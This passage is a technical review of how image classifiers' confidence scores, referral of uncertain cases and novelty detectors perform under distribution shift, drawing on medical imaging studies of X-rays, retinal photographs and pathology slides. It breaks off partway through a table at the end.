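Prevalence shift makes confidence wrong even if the network responds to every image correctly. The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

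new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new site / odds of disease at the old site)

The pneumonia rate is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so the odds are 0.342 / 0.658 = 0.52 and 0.012 / 0.988 = 0.0121. Suppose that pneumonia looks the same at both and that a model calibrated at Mount Sinai predicts only whether it is present. The model assigns an image a 90% probability of pneumonia, which is odds of 9. At the NIH, the correct odds for the same image are 9 × 0.0121 / 0.52 = 0.21, or a probability of 17%. The system would accept the prediction, but predictions like it would be wrong about five times out of six. To be right 90% of the time on images just at the threshold, the NIH would have to raise the threshold for pneumonia predictions to 99.7%.

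Moving the model the other way, from the NIH to Mount Sinai, leads to missed disease. If a model calibrated at the NIH predicts "no pneumonia" with 98% confidence, the odds of pneumonia there are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. At Mount Sinai the odds are about 43 times higher, or 0.87, so about 47% of patients with this result would have pneumonia.

The real sites differed in more than prevalence. At Mount Sinai, for example, an X-ray was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. But Zech and colleagues found poor calibration in both directions. The slope of the calibration plot, which should be 1, was 0.047 for a model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, and 10.4 for the reverse.

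### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues at Google made the first large comparison of calibration methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on photographs, newsgroup posts and online advertising data, then changed the test data by increasing amounts. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. The table shows the ECE on distorted CIFAR-10 images. For a quarter of the distortions, the ECE was above the figure in the last column.

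| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Every method got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling helped with mild distortions, but its temperature came from undistorted images and was wrong for the strongest distortions. On the advertising data, where the researchers replaced some input values at random, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles did best overall, although their median ECE on the advertising data was no better than the plain network's.

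### What each cure can and cannot fix

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence when its members disagree. Networks trained from random starting points give similar answers near the training data, but they may extrapolate differently. If three networks each assign 99% confidence, one to pneumonia, one to collapsed lung and one to normal, their average is about 33% for each and the X-ray goes to a radiologist. If all three learned to rely on the same hospital token, they agree and the average stays at 99%. The networks also share a list of labels and a training prevalence, so averaging does not directly correct for an unseen class or a change in disease rate.

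This may help explain why results vary with how researchers build the ensemble. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) combined three separately trained networks at a time and found better calibration under shift across eight tasks, four of them medical. Lehmann and colleagues trained five final layers on top of one fixed encoder, so all five received the same features. These ensembles helped only partly under moderate cloud, and for one encoder they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud.

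**Bayesian last layers** address extrapolation. An ordinary network uses one value for each weight, while a Bayesian layer uses a range of plausible values and averages over them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved for two categories that doing this in the last layer alone keeps confidence below a fixed limit, however far the input is from the training data. With a single feature φ, an average weight μ and a variance s² around it, the score difference becomes approximately

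z = μφ / √(1 + (π/8) s²φ²)

As φ grows, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so z levels off. With μ = 2 and s² = 1, confidence is 84% at φ = 1 and 95% at φ = 5, and it never exceeds 96%. An ordinary layer would give 88% at φ = 1 and 99.995% at φ = 5.

A limit of 96% is still above the X-ray service's threshold of 90%. Raising the variance to 4 lowers the limit to 83%, but it also lowers confidence at φ = 1 to 78%, so more of the familiar cases go to review, a trade-off Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used a Gaussian process, another Bayesian method, as the last layer. It roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A Bayesian last layer also cannot help when an unfamiliar image produces ordinary features, because it handles the image as if it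 were familiar. This may be one reason why the last-layer methods in the 2019 benchmark, which used different approximations, rarely beat the plain network.

**An extra class** gives the model a label for "none of these". An ordinary extra class isn't guaranteed to win on inputs far from the training data, because its score grows linearly and another category's score may grow faster. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker et al., 2024) solves this by computing the extra score from the squares of the features, with positive weights. If the pneumonia score grows as 4t and the extra score as 0.1t², the extra class overtakes pneumonia at t = 40 and stays ahead. The paper proves that the extra class wins for almost any input that is far enough away.

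The proof covers only distant inputs. For nearby ones, the extra class depends on the unrelated images that developers choose as examples of "none of these", and a new disease that looks like pneumonia may resemble none of them. Rashid and colleagues also note that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, already prevents scores from growing without limit. But confidence can still be high, because a lead of 10 is enough for 99.995% confidence.

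Kang and colleagues used the drift towards a constant to get a similar result. They trained networks to predict a reward for each possible decision: +1 for the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, naming one blindly earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that predicts its constant abstains. But if 95% of cases are normal, answering "normal" blindly earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, so the network would answer "normal" instead.

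Training on outliers teaches the network to give low confidence to images outside its task. Hein and colleagues used noise images as the outliers and searched near each one for the version that received the highest confidence. The table gives average confidence for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 95% | 95% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% |
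| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other categories) | 76% | 76% |

The method did not reduce accuracy on familiar images, but it had no effect on the unfamiliar photographs that most resembled the training data. An ordinary chest X-ray showing a new lung disease is more like those photographs than like noise. The method also did not remove the extrapolation problem. It raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 9.9 for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

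Roschewitz and colleagues instead added outliers to the data used to fit the calibration, mixing in about one photograph of a texture for every ten familiar images. This improved single models' calibration under shift, even on medical tasks, but often worsened it on familiar images, and it tended to harm ensembles. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so adding outliers mostly lowers confidence on every input and does little to pick out the unfamiliar ones.

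### Larger pretrained models

The networks in the 2019 benchmark were small by current standards. Developers now often adapt a model pretrained on a very large collection of images to their task. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three such models were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. On a newly collected version of the test set, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but in the newer models this partly offset their initial underconfidence.

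Recalibration removes that margin. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one newer model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar photographs, but it raised the ECE of another, EVA, by 0.034 under the strongest distortions.

The advantage did not carry over when Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and distorted the test images. Calibration error again rose along with the error rate, for both newer and older designs. They attribute the better results on ImageNet to pretraining on large numbers of similar images. Roschewitz and colleagues got more favourable results when they tested 420 models on real shifts, including changes of scanner and hospital. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, but recalibration still improved the adapted models considerably.

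Calibration can get much worse when the shift is severe, as the satellite study shows. The classifiers that Lehmann and colleagues tested averaged 84% accuracy on clean images, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% under moderate cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, it fell to 15%, and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud, so a test on familiar data would not have identified the safest one. Even after temperature scaling, the satellite-pretrained encoders had an average ECE of 0.40 under moderate cloud.

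In these tests, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions for human review barely raised accuracy among the rest when damage was severe, and for a few encoders accuracy fell. The clouds were simulated and the encoders stayed fixed, so fully retrained models might do better.

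## Whether referring uncertain cases still removes errors on images from new sites

Confidence-based routing assumes that when a hospital refers a model's least confident predictions, the rest contain a smaller share of errors, and that this share keeps falling as the hospital refers more. Researchers can test this on images with known diagnoses by setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions, then 20% and so on, and measuring the model's performance on the remainder each time. Plotting performance against the share referred gives a referral curve, which rises if the assumption holds. A risk-coverage curve shows the same relationship by plotting error against the share kept.

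*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Band and colleagues trained networks to detect at least moderate disease, the level at which international guidelines call for an eye specialist. They used 35,126 photographs from the United States for training, then tested the networks on 42,670 more from the same collection and 2,929 from India, which were noisier and came from different patients and equipment. Bayesian networks, which account for uncertainty in their own weights, did better than ordinary ones, but their uncertainty estimates still failed as a guide to referral on the Indian photographs.

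### Retinal photographs from another country

Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) examined this failure in detail in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*. The table gives a standard network's results, both without referral and averaged over all referral rates. AUC here measures how well the network's scores rank diseased eyes above healthy ones.

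| Photographs | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, average | AUC, no referral | AUC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | 95% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| India | 86% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Referral improved both accuracy and AUC on the American photographs. On the Indian photographs, accuracy rose less and AUC fell. AUC was 0.91 on the more confident half of the Indian photographs and 0.82 on the most confident 30%. Without referral, AUC was higher in India than in the United States, so a hospital that checked only this figure at the new site would have had no warning that AUC would fall with referral.

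Accuracy and AUC can move in opposite directions because healthy eyes may be rare among the accepted cases. Suppose the system accepts 90 diseased eyes and 10 healthy ones. It labels all the diseased eyes correctly, but it also labels five of the 10 healthy eyes as diseased, with scores as high as those of the diseased eyes. Accuracy is 95%, but AUC is only 0.75.

Referral therefore still removed errors from the Indian photographs on average, although the accuracy curve dipped in places. The sharpest fall in AUC came at a referral rate of around 60%, far above the 10% that the X-ray service can review.

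Most of the errors that remained after referral were false alarms. When the network missed disease, its confidence was usually low. But it labelled many healthy Indian eyes as diseased with high confidence, in some cases higher than for any healthy eye it labelled correctly.

Shifting every score by the same amount can produce this pattern. Suppose the Indian cameras add 4 points to every disease score, and a score above zero means "diseased". A healthy eye that would have scored −5, or 99% confidence in "healthy", now scores −1, or 73%. Another healthy eye that would have scored −1 now scores 3, or 95% confidence in "diseased". If the system refers cases below 90% confidence, it refers the first eye, which it classified correctly, and accepts its wrong prediction for the second.

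More advanced methods had the same problem. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averages the results. With it, accuracy on the Indian photographs rose from 89% with no referral to an average of 93%, but AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Srivastava and colleagues also tried REMEDIS, a training method meant to help medical models cope with new sites. In one stage, the network trains on unlabelled photographs, which here came from both countries. AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.82, and average accuracy rose by only one percentage point compared with no referral. The unlabelled stage had led the network to separate the photographs by country more strongly than by disease, perhaps because the two countries' photographs differed in contrast and resolution.

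### Referring the same share of each diagnosis

If the new cameras shift every score by the same amount, confidence still ranks the cases correctly within each diagnosis. Among the eyes labelled "diseased", those with the lowest scores remain the most likely to be healthy. Split referral therefore ranks the predictions for each diagnosis separately and refers the same share of each.

Suppose the model labels 600 of 1,000 photographs as diseased and 400 as healthy, and doctors can review 200. A single ranking might send them 180 "healthy" predictions and only 20 "diseased" ones, even though the false alarms are all among the "diseased" predictions. Split referral sends them 80 "healthy" and 120 "diseased" predictions. This effectively sets a separate threshold for each category, as the 2000 paper on multiple reject thresholds had proposed for cases where the probabilities are inaccurate.

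Domain-adversarial training changes the network itself. It adds unlabelled images from the new site to the training data and penalises features that reveal which site an image came from, so the network has to rely on features that the original and new sites share.

Srivastava and colleagues tested both repairs on the retinal photographs and on chest X-rays, training on one public X-ray collection and testing on another. The table gives averages over all referral rates. The X-ray results are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without a disease, averaged over five conditions.

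| Method | Retina, accuracy | Retina, AUC | X-ray, balanced accuracy | X-ray, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 91.7% | 0.87 | 75.4% | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.0% | 0.87 | 73.5% | 0.83 |
| Split referral | 94.4% | 0.96 | 84.4% | 0.88 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 96.0% | 0.98 | 84.6% | 0.88 |

On the retinal photographs, domain-adversarial training cut the average error rate among accepted cases from 8.3% to 4.0%. Only the two repairs had referral curves that rose steadily on average. The curves of the other eight methods, including the plain network, still dipped.

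Domain-adversarial training also improved calibration on the Indian photographs, reducing the ECE from 0.104 to 0.039. Split referral doesn't change confidence values, so the ECE stayed at 0.104, but the method still recovered most of the lost performance. Srivastava and colleagues show that accuracy under split referral rises steadily as long as more confident predictions are more often right, even when the confidence values are inaccurate.

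Both repairs require images from the new site, but not labels. Domain-adversarial training uses the images to train the network. Split referral uses them to estimate how confidence is distributed within each diagnosis, so a service that handles patients one at a time would have to set its thresholds from earlier patients. Each repair was tested on only one change of site per image type.

The X-ray results are harder to interpret. For each condition, between 46% and 59% of the training labels were positive, compared with 2% to 12% in the new collection. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, using a different method for each collection, so some apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

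### Four kinds of image and nine confidence scores

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested a wider range of shifts, using close-up photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. They simulated image faults by changing the brightness or adding blur, distortion or noise. For acquisition shift, they left some clinics, collections or laboratory batches out of the training data and tested on those. For manifestation shift, they left out some types of lesion or nodule.

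They compared nine confidence scores, including the softmax probability, its entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over the categories), several scores that use Monte Carlo dropout, and scores from methods that train a network to estimate its own reliability. For the plain softmax probability, the table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted cases averaged over all levels of coverage.

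| Images | No shift | Image faults | New clinic, collection or batch | Unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.544% | 0.913% | 0.799% | 49.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Cells | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.69% | 8.18% | – | 12.1% |

The area rose under every shift. For skin lesions, it was about 90 times as large on unseen subtypes as on familiar ones. The task was still to classify lesions as benign or malignant, so the correct label was always one of the model's options. But the unseen benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, much like the malignant lesions in the training data.

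An area of 49.3% means that about half of the accepted predictions were wrong, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. The area combines the model's accuracy with its ranking, so it doesn't show which of the two failed. If confidence carried no information, the error rate would be the same at every threshold, and the model must have been wrong on 49.3% of the lesions. If confidence ranked the cases perfectly, an overall error rate of e would give an area of

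e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e)

which reaches 49.3% only when e is about 81%. Unless the ranking was worse than chance, then, the model misclassified at least about half of the unseen subtypes. A hospital cannot fix that by moving the threshold a little.

On images from new clinics, the same skin-lesion model had an area of 0.799%, which means it averaged fewer than one error per hundred accepted cases. The error rate depended far more on whether the lesion type was familiar than on where the photographs came from.

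None of the nine scores reliably prevented silent failures. Bungert and colleagues got the best overall results by averaging the softmax probability over Monte Carlo dropout runs, but this only reduced the area from 23.1% to 22.1% on X-rays from new collections and made no difference on skin lesions. DeVries and Taylor's method, which trains a network to output a separate confidence value, had the lowest area on unseen lesion subtypes, 45.5%. But it did worse than softmax on familiar lesions (0.801% versus 0.544%) and on cells from new batches (51.4% versus 32.4%).

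The ranking of the scores could reverse between two examples of the same kind of shift. DeVries and Taylor's method beat all the others when the new clinic was Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, but did poorly when it was Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. Monte Carlo dropout made results worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. Bungert and colleagues suggest that making a score more reliable for one kind of image may make it less reliable for another. If so, a hospital can learn little from averages over many shifts about which score will work on its own images.

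They also looked at individual failures. Some malignant lesions from the New York clinic were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training data. Brightening a photograph could make a malignant lesion look benign in the same way. Most silent failures in the New York test were near the boundary between the two categories, where confidence should have been low, but some were deep among images of the wrong category. At least one severe failure on familiar data may have been mislabeled.

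Bernhardt and colleagues had found that no confidence score consistently beat softmax at detecting errors on medical images similar to the training data. In their 2023 benchmark, Bungert and colleagues found the same for images that differed from the training data, and concluded that current systems were not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

### Breast-cancer tissue from another hospital

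Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes, in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that the slides come from five Dutch medical centres, which used three types of scanner. In a widely used version called Camelyon17-WILDS, researchers train a model on about 302,000 small patches of tissue from three hospitals, tune it on patches from a fourth and test it on 85,000 from a fifth. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) still uses this split to test calibration on images from a new hospital.

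Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, included Camelyon17 in a benchmark of mostly non-medical images. They tested a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, and a vision transformer pretrained on everyday photographs. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for some of the combinations they tested. Deep Gamblers trains the network with an extra option to abstain.

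| Network and confidence score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, softmax | 1.01% | 14.3% |
| Convolutional, Deep Gamblers with dropout | 0.43% | 27.3% |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.009% | 6.25% |
| Transformer, softmax with dropout | 0.005% | 30.4% |

The transformer did better than the convolutional network at the new hospital, but its average error rate among accepted cases still rose from about one in 11,000 to one in 16. For each network, the confidence score that looked better at the familiar hospitals was much worse at the new one. A hospital that tested confidence scores only on its own slides could therefore pick the wrong one for a partner hospital. Results for the convolutional network varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged the results of ten runs.

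No published alternative beat softmax-based scores across the benchmark's full range of shifts. Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding puts softmax at a disadvantage. When one class scores far above the rest, standard 32-bit precision can round the confidence to exactly 100%, so predictions with different confidence levels end up tied. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this lowered the transformer's chance of ranking a right prediction above a wrong one from 95% to 86%. Using 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before softmax largely avoids the problem.

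Rabanser and Papernot found the same weakness in their own 2025 test on Camelyon17. They concluded that abstaining no longer picked out the easy images, and recommended combining it with a more robust ranking or a way to detect the shift.

### Cases where referral still helped

Referral has worked better in segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour instead of choosing a label. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) tested referral in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* on several collections of scans, including heart scans from three new scanner makers and prostate scans from five new institutions. They trained five networks on each task and used the average overlap between the networks' outlines as the confidence score. Low overlap meant the networks disagreed and a person should check the scan.

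This score ranked the scans almost as well as possible on every collection, but averaging one network's uncertainty over all the pixels was clearly better than random referral only for the heart and prostate scans. Networks may have more ways to disagree about a complete outline than about a single label.

Some of the new prostate scans showed a coil placed inside the patient, which was absent from the training data. The outlines were often badly wrong, but the five networks tended to make different mistakes, so the low overlap between their outlines revealed the problem. In one kidney scan, all five outlined the same masses outside the kidneys, and their agreement made the wrong result look reliable. Zenk and colleagues also found that the best method for recognising unfamiliar scans was not among the best at finding bad outlines, because models handle some unfamiliar scans well and fail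 on some familiar ones.

Referring uncertain cases still removed errors in the segmentation and retinal tests when researchers ranked cases by a measure that still differed between correct and wrong predictions. They used disagreement between networks for segmentation and the order of confidence within each diagnosis for retinal photographs.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for a similar signal inside a single classifier. They point out that an image's features can change in ways that barely affect softmax confidence. Their method, CANARY, checks whether the part of the features that softmax confidence misses is typical of the predicted category. It ranked predictions at least as well as softmax confidence did in 382 of 385 tests under shift, across five networks. The largest gains came on natural changes, such as drawings in place of photographs. This is stronger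 evidence for an alternative to softmax than the earlier benchmarks found, but the tests used everyday images, not medical ones.

A check on features can also fail if the features look normal. In teledermatology, where doctors diagnose skin conditions from photographs sent to them, *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026) describes valid but unfamiliar photographs that produce normal features. The model misclassifies these photographs, and scores designed to detect outliers miss them.

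## What novelty detectors measure and which confident errors they can see

A novelty detector adds a second test to confidence-based routing, so the system also sends a person any input that looks unlike the training data, even if the classifier is confident. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists 24 notable methods, which use almost as many different scores. Most detectors use the classifier's output, its internal features, or a separate model of what familiar inputs look like.

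### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest novelty score is the highest softmax probability, which the X-ray service already uses as its confidence. A confident error has passed the 90% routing threshold, so a detector based on the same number can catch it only with a higher threshold. The hospital could get the same result by raising the routing threshold.

The energy score also takes account of the size of the logits, which softmax ignores:

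energy score = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the same 93.6% confidence as logits of −5, −8 and −9, but the energy scores are 5.07 and −4.93. If familiar X-rays usually score around 5, an X-ray that scores −4.93 stands out. The score fails when a novel image produces large logits. The X-ray of the unseen lung disease in the earlier example had logits of 6, 2 and 1, which give an energy score of 6.02, so the detector would rate it as more familiar than the ordinary pneumonia case.

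### Distances between features

A feature-based detector measures how far an image's features, from which the network computes the logits, are from the features of the training images.

For the Mahalanobis distance, developers calculate the average features μ of each category and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The squared distance between an image with features z and category c is

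(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the detector uses the distance to the closest category. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which familiar images rarely vary. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1. An image 2 units away on the second has (2/0.5)² = 16.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an input to, say, its 50th closest training image, instead of using the averages. It works for clusters of any shape, but it can fail when there are many features, because a few training images may then be close neighbours of a large share of all inputs, including novel ones.

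### Models of the inputs themselves

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. The score relies on the network rebuilding new images of familiar kinds well and images of unfamiliar kinds badly. Salehi and colleagues report that neither always happens. For example, shifting a familiar image by a single pixel can produce a large error.

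A density model estimates p(x), how likely an image x is under the training distribution, and the detector flags images with low p(x). Salehi and colleagues note that some density models give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

### AUROC and the miss rate at 95%

Researchers usually report two measures of a novelty detector. One is AUROC, which is the AUC from earlier sections applied to novelty. It is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random novel one, so guessing gives 0.5.

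The miss rate at 95%, which papers call FPR@95, is the share of novel inputs that pass when researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. A detector that scored inputs at random would miss 95% of the novel ones.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still have a high miss rate. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 17 detectors on five combinations of network and image collection. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.849, missed 59.2% of novel images on average. Miss rates can be far higher outside photography. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict material properties, five detectors had overall miss rates between 92.8% and 94.7%, barely better than random scoring.

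### Novelty and error

Both measures count how many novel inputs a detector finds, while the hospital wants to find wrong predictions. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the two questions. Even a perfect novelty detector would have these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Passes a correct prediction | Passes an error |
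| **Unfamiliar input** | Flags a correct prediction | Flags an error |

If all 60 of the X-ray service's daily confident errors are on ordinary X-rays, a perfect novelty detector will find none of them. It would also miss all 15 brain tumours that Pagonis and colleagues' network misdiagnosed with more than 90% confidence, because the test scans came from the same collections as the training scans.

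The detector also flags cases the model got right. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. If a detector flagged every photograph at the first step, about 80% of its flags would fall on correct predictions. A photograph also doesn't become novel at any obvious level of brightness, so benchmark builders have to choose one.

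Novelty detection is most useful for inputs from unseen classes. The model cannot label these inputs correctly, so it has misclassified every one that the detector flags.

Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors on two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, including new classes, altered photographs and adversarial inputs. Detectors that were very good at identifying novelty could still miss many errors, and the best detector of novelty was not reliably the best detector of errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing, likewise treats novelty as at best a rough proxy for error.

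One solution, used by Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, is to accept a prediction only if the input passes a novelty threshold and the confidence passes a separate threshold. Adding a novelty score clearly helped when the unfamiliar images looked very different from the training data, but only marginally when they looked similar. Training that improves novelty detection can also weaken the confidence test. A method called CutMix, for example, made a network better at recognising handwritten digits as novel, but made its confidence worse at ranking errors below correct predictions on familiar photographs.

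### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier have a flaw that no better formula can repair. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A novelty detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
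2. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own categories apart. It has no reason to learn features that don't help with that.
3. A distance between features therefore measures whether an input is unusual in the respects the classifier happened to learn. An output score measures whether the classifier hesitates between its labels.
4. Both can disagree with novelty. A new kind of object may have the same learned features as a known one, and a familiar image may be ambiguous.
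5. If novel and familiar inputs have the same features, they also have the same logits, so no score computed from either can separate them.

The last step follows logically. How much it matters in practice depends on how often the features of novel and familiar inputs overlap, which most of the paper's experiments address.

In the simplest example, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

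They then trained a simple linear classifier on the features that ImageNet networks, which are trained on a thousand categories, produce for both familiar and novel images. This was meant to estimate the best possible result, since a real detector would never have the novel images to train on. The classifier still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of other objects chosen to resemble it. A more flexible classifier might do better, so the remaining error is only an estimate of the unavoidable error.

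Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated a particular novel collection from ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one collection made the detector worse on others, so a hospital that doesn't know what the next disease will look like can't choose the right combinations in advance.

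Output scores also worked poorly on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes a network uncertain about the label even though the photograph is ordinary. When the researchers compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

Across 14 networks and three collections of novel images, the highest softmax probability missed 66.5% of the novel images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Energy, the largest logit and entropy each missed more than 60% on average. In a language test, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another missed at least 95% of sentences from a different source, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could still label a sentence correctly after failing to flag it as novel.

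### How far the evidence reaches

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give reason to treat the 60% figure as an average over easy and hard cases and over strong and weak networks. They tried 21 detectors on a strong classifier, EVA02-L, and reported the best result for each novel collection:

| Novel images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% |
| NINCO, checked by hand for familiar objects | 16.9% |
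| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because an operator would have to choose a detector before seeing the novel images. The ImageNet-OOD result may also reflect earlier exposure, since its images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that EVA02-L had trained on. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply in other networks trained on ImageNet-21k.

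The last row comes from 655 images in ImageNet's test data that were labelled incorrectly and show objects from none of its thousand categories. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of the eight ordinary classifiers and 21 detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried missed at least 64.4% of these images. The images are unusually difficult, since the people who labelled ImageNet had already got them wrong, but a new disease that doctors would at first mistake for pneumonia poses a similar problem.

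A detector can also score badly because the benchmark is faulty. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, to a benchmark of scanned documents that counted memos as novel even though the model had been trained on memos. When memos were removed from the training data, the same detector scored 0.911. Li and colleagues' result for dogs does not have this flaw, because dogs were absent from the training data.

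Balachandran's findings on 19 corrected tests largely agree with those of Li and colleagues. A classifier given labelled novel examples could separate them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The network often contained the information needed, but the detectors couldn't identify which features carried it. This supports Li and colleagues' point about irrelevant features more than their point about features that overlap completely.

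### Combined scores and a second set of features

Combining output scores with feature distances should catch more if the two fail on different images. Li and colleagues added a rescaled Mahalanobis score to the softmax probability and also tested ViM, an established combined method. Both helped on photographs of textures, but neither consistently beat the separate scores on the other collections. They add that no combination helps when the features are the same.

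Yang, Kim and Bahk got better results by combining different signals. Their detector, CORE, splits an image's features into the part that lies along the classifier's weights for the predicted category and the remainder, which doesn't affect that category's logit. For familiar images of one category, the remainders tend to point in a similar direction. CORE measures how well a new image's remainder matches that direction and adds the result to the energy score. In two tests, the correlation between the two signals was only 0.30 and 0.40, so one could often detect novel images that the other missed.

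CORE beat both of its components on all five combinations of network and image collection. Compared with energy alone, it raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.849 and cut the share of novel images missed from 66.3% to 59.2%. This counts against the claim that combining scores brings no consistent benefit, but CORE still missed most novel images.

The experiments also show that it is risky to pick a detector by its results on another network. One detector, ASH, had an AUROC of 0.837 on one ImageNet network and 0.368 on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also reports that detector rankings don't transfer for models that match images to text.

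A second network can supply features that the classifier never learned. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite pictures or photographs of food. A network can tell a forest from a river without encoding that the image is a satellite picture, and they proved that, under idealised assumptions, training discards this information completely. They then placed a filter in front of the classifier. The filter compares images using features from a network pretrained on a broad range of images, and rejects an image if it is too far from its 50th nearest training image.

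The table gives average miss rates over ten datasets for a nearest-neighbour detector.

| Novel images | Classifier's features | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
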